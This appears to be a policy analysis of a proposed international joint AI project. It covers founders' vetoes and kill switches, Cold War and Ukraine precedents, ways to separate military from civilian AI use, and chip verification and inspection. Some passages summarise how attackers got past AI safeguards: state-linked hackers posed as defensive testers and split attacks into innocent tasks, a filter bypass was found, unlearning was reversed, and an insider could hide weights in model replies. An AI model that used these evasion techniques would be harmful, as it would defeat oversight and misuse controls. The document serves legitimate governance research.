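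After the vote, the project has to decrypt the new weights, which also takes six of the nine founders. Any four can therefore block decryption, even though four average allies hold only 7.5% of the votes. MacAskill doesn't say whether the vote to deploy would oblige the founders to decrypt, so a government that had lost that vote might still try to stop deployment by refusing.

The data centres then have to stay on. On a plain reading of MacAskill, any one of the founders' leaders could shut them down with a kill switch, though he may mean that the leaders would have to use their switches together.

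| What the United States needs | Rule | Smallest group that could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval to deploy the model | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | One founder if no outside votes help, otherwise usually four |
| Decrypted weights | Six of nine founders | Four founders |
| Running data centres | No founder uses a kill switch | One founder |

An ally would hesitate to use the kill switch, since doing so would cut off its own companies and hospitals along with the Pentagon, and it could expect the United States to retaliate. But the threat alone might be enough to pressure the United States. The kill switch is also the most damaging of the three powers, because it would stop the old models as well as the new one. In MacAskill's milder version, each founder can destroy only its own share of the chips, so the United States could keep its share running. That share would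 probably cover its military needs, since Forethought expects most use of such models to be commercial.

MacAskill included these powers to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. Completely removing the danger to American operations would also remove the protection he wants for everyone else. The divided weights and the kill switches appear in his proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it, so anyone who reads only the treaty will miss two of the three ways of stopping the model.

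### Britain in 1946 and Ukraine in 2025

Soon after the Second World War, the United States cut Britain off from atomic technology the two countries had worked on together. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill combined their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 they initialled a note promising full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Both documents were secret. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to give atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if he had seen the agreement.

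British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but Britain had no plants to produce the material for one. It decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, more than six years after the act. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958. Britain wasn't fighting a major war when the act passed, so it had time to find a substitute. A defence ministry would still notice that a close ally broke a promise within two years, through a legislature that had never heard of it. This is a reason to distrust secret assurances between leaders and to prefer a treaty that parliaments have debated and approved.

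The Quebec Agreement also gave Britain and the United States a veto over each other's use of the bomb against anyone else. Britain consented in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima, so its veto did not obstruct the bomb's use. But the two countries were fighting the same enemy at the time. Leading American senators were appalled when they learned of the veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up the following January. A modern Senate might well react the same way to MacAskill's voting rules.

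Ukraine's case is closer to the sequence in the objection. Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in public at the White House on 28 February 2025. A few days later, while Ukraine was fighting a full-scale invasion, the United States paused military aid and then intelligence sharing. Ukrainian users also lost access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government system. The United States resumed intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

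The pause in intelligence lasted about a week. Russian troops recaptured most of the Ukrainian-held territory in Russia's Kursk region around the same time, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the missing intelligence. But Russia had been attacking there for months, so the effect of the pause is hard to judge. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which helped, though it has far fewer satellites than the United States.

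The United States had used Ukraine's dependence as leverage, and Ukraine had no time to find a full substitute. A copy of an AI model would have protected Ukraine more than a copy of yesterday's satellite images, because images of a moving front are out of date within hours or days. Ukraine also had no treaty right to the intelligence and no vote on whether to stop it. The episode is therefore better evidence of the danger of depending on one government's goodwill than of the danger of depending on a board. MacAskill's kill switches would bring back some of the danger of depending on one government, since one government could again act alone.

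### Whether a treaty is safer than a contract

Without a joint project, most of the allies in the Forethought plan would go on buying access to frontier models from American companies rather than building their own. The June halt showed that Washington can end that access without asking them. A treaty that gave them a right to the models and a vote on any decision to withdraw access would make them more secure than they are now, even though they would still depend on others.

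Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill took as a model, offers some support. According to Forethought, its members invested capital and paid for what they used, and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits and access to technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network for its first 15 years, so the other members accepted heavy American influence in exchange for a stake in the system. But a state that lost a telephone link could usually route its calls another way.

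MacAskill's draft wouldn't yet give allies the security promised in this reply. Members may buy access to the models that the project chooses to offer, but nothing obliges the project to keep serving them during a dispute. The treaty's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. Under that wording, the United States could arguably use its own 52% to withdraw a model from its allies, much as it did in June. The summary's broader phrase, "deployment decisions", might include withdrawal.

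A government can also break a treaty. An ally that sued for access in an American court during a war would probably get little help. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on, because the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Allies would have to rely on their own leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to stop selling the machines that print advanced chips. But the harm to the United States would build over years, while an ally would be hurt the same day it lost a model.

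The United States, by contrast, already has several domestic suppliers that it can compel by law, and it would be giving them up for a system in which it sometimes needed permission. The same treaty could therefore make Britain's supply more secure and America's less secure, so the Pentagon and Britain's Ministry of Defence could reach opposite conclusions about it and both be right. Belfield's plan avoids most of the American problem by leaving the decisions in Washington, but the allies would then be consulted, and perhaps receive licensed copies, instead of having votes.

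### Local copies, reserved compute and guaranteed notice

A joint project could protect its members from being cut off in three main ways, which cover different steps in the sequence.

| Protection | What it guards against | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A local copy of the weights | Sudden loss of permission, and loss of updates for some months | The copy ages, may refuse some tasks, and needs chips to run on |
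| Reserved compute | Partners giving the chips to someone else | The chips are useless without weights, and a kill switch may cover them |
| Guaranteed notice | Disputes that build up slowly | The notice may be shorter than the time needed to find a replacement |

A local copy helps most in a short war. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was using, even after their relationship had broken down completely. A member would still want to test each copy before relying on it, and would want the right to fine-tune it, in case the other members had trained it to refuse military tasks. A project might limit copies to a few members because of the risk of theft, and the rest would have to depend on other protections.

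Reserved compute only helps a member that has a copy of the model or a firm right to use it. Running a model for one country's armed forces takes far fewer chips than training it, so most of the nine founders could afford enough on their own territory. Chips reserved in another country's data centre offer less security, because the host government controls the building and the electricity. In either case, the treaty would have to ensure that the other founders' kill switches could not shut down the reserved chips.

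Advance notice of a cutoff is easy to give and doesn't require anyone to hand over weights, but it works only if it is longer than the time needed to find a replacement. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to move its work to other companies' models, which were ready to take over, but after 189 days it still had about a tenth of its classified work left to move. If a project had a monopoly on frontier training, a member that lost access might need years to replace it. Notice would have helped Britain in 1946, which had years of peace to prepare, and it would have given the allies time to plan in June 2026. It would not have helped Ukraine much, because a country under invasion can't build a satellite fleet in six months.

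A long notice period also creates a safety risk. If the project discovered that a deployed model was deceiving its users or helping people to make biological weapons, it would want to withdraw the model that day. It could exempt such emergencies from the notice rule, but then a government could cut off a partner without notice just by claiming that the model was unsafe.

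## Testing whether military and civilian use can be separated

Many of these disputes would go away if a joint project could govern the civilian use of frontier AI and leave each state to run its own military use. A project that included rivals might instead ban military use and share the civilian benefits. Both plans require distinguishing military from civilian use, but frontier AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both. The first plan is less demanding because armed forces will identify themselves to gain an exemption, whereas under a ban they will try to look like civilians.

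### Why one model serves both

A model finds a software flaw in the same way whether the user then writes a patch or an attack. It is even harder to separate military from civilian use in logistics, where a request to schedule fuel deliveries to forty depots at the lowest cost is the same whether the depots serve supermarkets or tank battalions.

Biology has the same problem. In June 2026 Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a kind of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this and the results it had to predict were unpublished. Anthropic acknowledged that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. So a developer may produce a skill with military uses without meaning to.

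Military use is also different from harmful use. Some military uses are harmless, such as the NSA patching the Pentagon's computers, and civilians can do harm, as when a gang attacks a hospital. AI companies design their safeguards to stop harm. A treaty that relied on those safeguards to keep armies from using AI models would let through most of the translation, planning and office work that armies do with them, while blocking some civilian security researchers.

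### When states have managed to limit dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why states have agreed on limits for some dual-use technologies and failed to do so for others. It places each technology on two scales.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how fast a state can convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring to catch cheating.

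The second scale is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Integration makes monitoring more dangerous, because an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about many other things.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to a treaty: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections are risky but less necessary: warships in the 1920s |
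| Hard to tell apart | States need inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear fuel | The "dead zone", where states need inspections and can't tolerate them: cyber weapons, drones |

A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from known open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

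Military and civilian uses of satellites became harder to tell apart over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verification, because American officials thought they could spot a weapon in orbit themselves. In the following decade, engineers developed spacecraft that could dock with satellites, and the same craft could be used to repair a satellite or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed.

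Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and only one of those, biotechnology, produced a treaty. That was the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of verification. The pattern is clear, but five cases are few, the coding rests on judgement, and politics often pushed in the same direction. (Détente was collapsing during the first anti-satellite talks.)

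Their evidence also leaves out technologies that only enhance weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They say that including these technologies would have strengthened their result, since no treaty limits any of them, but they concede that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their view that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

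### Where frontier AI falls on the two scales

Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart by nearly every measure. The Pentagon buys the same models as the public, so both uses share one development path. Converting a model from civilian to military use can take days, if the Pentagon's account of how quickly it installed Gemini is right. Deployment is a partial exception, because armed forces run some models on isolated networks with their own hardware. But outsiders can't see into those networks, and the models on them may have the same weights as the ones a bank uses.

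Integration is high and rising. Most of the Pentagon's staff have used its AI platform, and civilian use is far wider. Prices are falling. In June Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model. That was less than half the price of the Mythos version that Fable 5 replaced. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November price as $8.

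Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed moving AI on the first scale. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies whose members would put verifiable digital marks on military AI, run it on distinct hardware, or develop it on isolated networks. They take the missile silos as a precedent.

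The precedent is weaker than it looks because the superpowers built silos to help their missiles survive an attack, and the clearer line between military and civilian use was a side effect. Isolated networks also have a military benefit, and armed forces already use them. Marks have no military benefit, and a state that wanted to cheat would leave them off. Marks could help a ministry seeking an exemption prove that a system is military, but a missing mark wouldn't prove that a system is civilian.

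In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states could ban attacks on hospital networks, whatever tool the attacker uses. Vaynman and Volpe admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, but no ministry would have to give up a model.

### A line by user

A joint project that still wanted to divide a model's uses could draw the line in five places. The simplest is between users. Anthropic already does this with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. The company checks an organisation once instead of judging each request, and approved users lose little.

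An outsider can get round the separation between military and civilian use by stealing an approved user's login or working through an approved organisation. This is easier for a state, whose armed forces can ask a university or a private company to run the model for them. China's military already buys AI from both.

Drawing the line by user can separate a defence ministry from a bank, but it can't separate the two jobs of an agency such as the NSA, which both defends networks and breaks into them. This distinction is enough for a military exemption, which only requires the project to identify the defence ministry. Even then, a government could escape the project's rules by labelling a civilian programme military.

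Controlling access to a model can separate military from civilian use only for a limited time, because open-weight models catch up and anyone can download and use them without approval. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, restricting access to a new model keeps its cyber capabilities from everyone else for about half a year.

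### A line by declared purpose

Governments that export weapons often ask the buyer to certify how the weapons will be used. A joint project could similarly ask users to state their purpose, then compare it with their actual use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests, so it has the records such a check would need.

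Users can get round this by lying about who they are and what they are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had got into a few. The hackers claimed to work for cyber security firms and to be doing defensive testing. They also broke the attack into small tasks that looked innocent separately. Anthropic eventually noticed the pattern by checking its records and banned the accounts, but some of the break-ins had already happened.

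An honest declaration can also go out of date. An agency may ask for a list of flaws to repair, then give the list to its hackers the next day. The project wouldn't detect this, because the second use doesn't involve the model.

States ran into this problem during the anti-satellite (ASAT) talks, when the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American officials insisted in a 1979 memorandum, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". The Americans struggled to find a way for Moscow to check this declaration of purpose.

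### A line by type of query

The third option is to screen each request, regardless of who sends it. Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic said in June that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers broad. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

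The filters did well in early tests. They stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters on any topic) and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Within weeks of the launch, somebody found a way past the filter, and the American government responded by halting foreign access in June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is little evidence of how well it would block techniques that nobody has found yet.

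A filter also blocks some harmless requests, and these make up a larger share of what it blocks when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a joint project receives one million security queries, of which 1% are offensive, and its filter blocks 95% of the offensive queries and 5% of the rest. It would block 9,500 offensive queries and 49,500 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
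| Offensive queries | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Other queries | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags 59,000 queries, and only 9,500 of them (16%) are offensive. The other 84% come from people doing legitimate work. Spending five minutes on each flagged query would take reviewers about 4,900 hours, which is a full working week for more than 120 people. The reviewers would also see the agencies' secret queries along with everyone else's.

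For half of the flagged queries to be offensive, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the non-offensive ones. Developers are making progress in reducing these errors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If the filter in the example flagged 55% fewer queries but still caught the same 9,500 offensive ones, it would flag about 26,500 queries, 36% of them offensive.

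The 500 offensive queries that get through matter more to a defence ministry whose rival is using the same model. The rival can also rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider that notices the repetition can close the account, so this figure is probably too high for a rival with few accounts.

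Filters can lower a model's performance even outside security work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites Anthropic's own results for the 5.1 models, in which Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. In favour of the filters, paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker model, so the attackers never got help from the stronger one.

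### Taking skills out of the model

Filters don't restrict a member that holds the model's weights, because the member can run the model without the filters. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning.

Unlearning has been easy to reverse in experiments. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models forget a set of facts and then fine-tuned them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest, so the unlearning methods had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

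Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons when training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and a state's weapons scientists already have that information.

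Both methods suit knowledge that civilians rarely need, but they work badly for cyber security, because a model uses the same code-reading skill to attack software as to repair it. They don't help with logistics, where there are no dangerous facts to leave out. The virus test also suggests that a strong model can work out some things that nobody set out to teach it.

### A line by size of training run

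The last option is to limit or monitor training runs above a certain size, as the Forethought plan does at 10^27 operations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder version that would require the United States and China to declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He thinks training compute is a defensible thing to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

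He also describes how the limit could weaken. A state could hide a cluster, or divide one run among several companies or countries so that each part stays under the limit. Better algorithms weaken the limit even if no one cheats. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, after three years a run just under 10^27 operations would produce a model that would have taken 8×10^27 when the states signed. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress in AI. If so, the limit would weaken quickly.

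Users can also get more out of a model by using more compute when they run it. In the 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models needed more tokens to solve tasks that would take a human longer. A state with plenty of chips could therefore attempt longer operations with the same model, and a limit on training would not prevent this.

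Even a perfect limit on the size of training runs would not separate military from civilian use. Companies carry out the largest runs mainly to sell the models, while the narrow systems that steer drones need little compute. The limit would control who can build a frontier model, but not what they do with it afterwards.

### Safe and dangerous atomic work

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan drew a similar line, reserving dangerous atomic work for an international authority. It classed work as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon. Under the plan, states and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and, with some supervision, generate power in reactors that used up their fuel without making more.

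The board deliberately ignored purpose. If only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules whatever their stated purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions.

The board counted on denaturing to make the range of safe activities large enough to be useful. The authority would mix the fuel with another form of the same element, so that the fuel still worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Time called this the "heart & soul" of the report. That April, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) carried a more careful statement from twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of them members of the board. They said that denaturing would help but could not provide safety alone. A state that wanted to reverse it would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a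 significant number of bombs. If it already had a plant, it would need only some months.

Denaturing did not work as hoped for plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a successful 1962 test of a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. The government kept the test secret until 1977. The department's later assessment, *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon, though some are less convenient. Denaturing has worked better for uranium, and most nuclear power stations today run on fuel too dilute for a bomb.

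A joint AI project that gave its members a model without its military skills would be distributing something like denatured fuel, but the removal would be easier to reverse. Reversing denaturing in 1946 took a large plant and probably more than a year, which gave other states time to react. Someone with a model's weights needs no such plant to restore the skills and can fine-tune the model in private.

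Atomic control also had a natural starting point in uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the problem would have been vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from "clay or iron". Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they are a worse starting point because the same chips also serve nearly every civilian use.

The board expected that the line it drew "will not stay fixed", and wanted the international authority to do research so that it would know when to move the line. An AI project would need to do the same, and more often. The board's work also suggests regulating acts that inspectors can observe rather than the purpose behind them. For AI, the best candidate is a very large training run.

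### Whether outsiders could spot a superintelligence project

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be an exception. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, so outsiders could tell it from most civilian AI. Until it succeeded, neither the economy nor the armed forces would depend on it, so inspectors would learn few other secrets, particularly if the state kept its military computers elsewhere.

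They also argue that verification need not be perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. The numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion depends on the low payoff of 2, which reflects their view that even the winner of a race would probably face war or lose control of its own system. A government that valued a secret victory at 12 would do better by racing at any p, so inspectors' findings would not change its choice.

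The claim about detection is weaker for a company than for a secret government programme. Companies already build enormous data centres for commercial models, and some openly hope to reach superintelligence. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A satellite can show that the cluster exists, but not what it is training. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

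If they are right anyway, inspectors could confirm that nobody outside the joint project was training a model above the threshold. This would help a great deal in enforcing a ban on rival projects, because inspectors would be looking for a few very large objects before any dangerous model existed. Separating military from civilian uses of a finished model would mean judging millions of small requests, and satellites can't help with that. The joint project would still receive the request to schedule fuel for forty depots, and couldn't tell whether the depots belonged to a supermarket or an army.

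## Checking what inspection would reveal

Satellites can find a large data centre, but to learn what it is training, other states have to put people or instruments inside. A defence ministry would worry about what else those states might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this worry is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### Too little openness or too much

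In their theory, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming, than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the other state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Suppose a state that secretly tries to build a banned weapon has a probability λ of succeeding in any one period. The attempt costs k, and the weapon would be worth G. The other side always notices a success, and it notices a failed attempt with probability τ. The cheat then loses S, the reward for complying. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the state complies if

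(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

With invented values of λ = 0.1, G = 100, k = 1 and S = 20, τ must be at least 0.39. If inspections that thorough would also show a rival how to disable the state's air defences, and the state can safely allow a τ of at most 0.25, then no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could let inspectors see everything. That result depends on treating each government as a single calculating actor. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

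In one of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could have endangered Saddam Hussein, because the office that had hidden the programmes also protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Similarly, a state that refuses to open a data centre may be cheating, or it may fear how inspectors would use what they saw.

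Britain between the world wars was hiding weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a workable level of inspection for their treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that their own country couldn't accept them. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could also tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons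 they gave off.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety. The cases are good evidence that the problem is common, but they can't show how often it decides the outcome.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

The problem is worse when other secrets share a site with the thing being limited. Suppose one building runs a commercial chatbot in one hall and intelligence work in the next. An inspector could learn:

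- Where the site is and how much it can do. A count of the chips would show how big a model the state could train, and how much AI its forces could run in a war. The Pentagon has admitted that it is short of compute, but a rival would like to know how short.
- How to attack it or break in, from the guards' routines, the power and cooling, and the network connections.
- How its models are designed. The wiring between chips hints at how engineers divide a model among them, and specialists may get more clues from power use and electromagnetic emissions.
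- What kind of work it does. Training uses power differently from answering queries, and a sudden rise in secret queries might give away a coming operation.

If inspectors stayed out of the secret hall, the state might hide a training run there. The risk depends on the hall's size. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 20,000 chips would take about 19 months to reach the Forethought plan's threshold of 10^27 operations, while 100,000 chips would take less than four. So inspectors could probably stay out of a hall if they knew that it was small and that no fast cables connected it to the chips next door.

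Inspectors could check the size of the data hall from outside. If each chip and its cooling need two kilowatts, 20,000 chips draw 40 megawatts. A meter on the power line would show whether the hall stayed within that limit, but it would also record when the hall was busy. A transformer that can't supply more than 40 megawatts would enforce the same limit without recording any activity.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar compromise. Inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman think access to those bases might have given the United States targeting information, and that imperfect monitoring may have been enough.

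### Checking chips without reading their work

Several groups have tried to design an AI equivalent of the missile sensor that would check one fact about a chip and reveal as little else as possible.

The simplest thing to check is a chip's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a coded message and its reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software of this kind for its customers. Rivals may not trust such tools. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied there were any.

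Some Nvidia chips can also encrypt data while they process it and sign a report about the software they are running. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on this kind of protection. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extract secret keys and forge the reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the state that owns the data centre has that access.

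In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, in a case designed to resist tampering. This processor would monitor the chip and enforce an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding separate devices that tap the cables between chips or measure the chips' power use, so that inspectors could rely less on the chipmaker. In one version, the owner records a mathematical fingerprint of everything the chips did. Inspectors pick pieces of the work at random, and a sealed computer on the site reruns them to check that they match the fingerprint. Only a pass or fail result leaves the building. If 1% of the recorded pieces are not what the owner declared, 300 random checks have a 95% chance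 of finding at least one.

Rerunning is complicated because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this when comparing models' outputs with those of a trusted copy. From 300 tokens of output, its method could detect almost perfectly whether someone had substituted a compressed version of the model. The test covered running a model, and training is harder to check.

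A zero-knowledge proof would reveal the least. It is a cryptographic method of showing that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but it is very slow. *zkLLM* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaks | Built or designed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed signals | The chip is within a certain distance | Rough location, even of secret sites | Built |
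| Signed reports | A known program is running on a genuine chip | Which program, and on how many chips | Built, but an owner may be able to forge them |
| Second processor | The chip obeyed a set rule | In principle, only whether it obeyed | Designed |
| Taps and reruns | The recorded work matches what the owner declared | Amount and timing of work, and its content if the sealed computer fails | Parts tested, whole system only designed |
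| Zero-knowledge proofs | Somebody did the calculation correctly | Almost nothing else | Built for small models, too slow for frontier training |

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Even if they all worked, inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips. The methods are also much better suited to checking the size of a training run than the purpose of a model. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, and that nothing comparable can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. A defence ministry could therefore reasonably be more willing to accept a limit on training than to promise to prove that its models have no military use.

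### Staff and theft

A joint project's foreign employees would be there all year, while inspectors visit for only a few days. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, drew up for AI models. The highest is meant to stop the best state espionage services, which may have more than 1,000 people working on an operation. These services might simultaneously recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and attack the network.

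Vetting would be slow, since a standard American background check can take months or even years. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and excluding them would hurt a national project as well as a joint one. In a joint project, American investigators would also depend on other governments to vet their own citizens. The Manhattan Project accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a spy. But Americans also passed secrets from Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass.

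The number of people who can copy the weights probably matters more than their nationality. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in any year, the chance of a theft within five years would be about 22% with 50 such people. It would be about 89% with 450, the total if each of nine founding members insisted on 50 of its own. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights.

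After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the NSA required two people to approve risky actions. A joint project, unlike a purely national one, could require the two approvers to come from different countries. A government that had recruited one of its own citizens would then still need a foreigner's help.

Thieves might also steal a model through its replies. A slow connection protects a large file well, since two terabytes would take more than five years to send at one gigabyte a day. But a project that served nine countries would have to send out far more than a gigabyte a day, and an insider could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) tests a way to catch this by rerunning replies on a trusted computer. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method slowed such a theft more than 200-fold.

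A joint project would therefore be easier to steal from than a national one if its members insisted on their own staff and their own copies. With one site and a short access list, it might be safer than the present arrangement, in which several American companies each hold frontier weights. However, spies would also put more effort into breaking into a single store. American agencies have not publicly addressed this comparison. The closest they have to a stated position is a June 2026 presidential memo directing them to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, which did not cover sharing with allies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

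### Testing new models before partners see them

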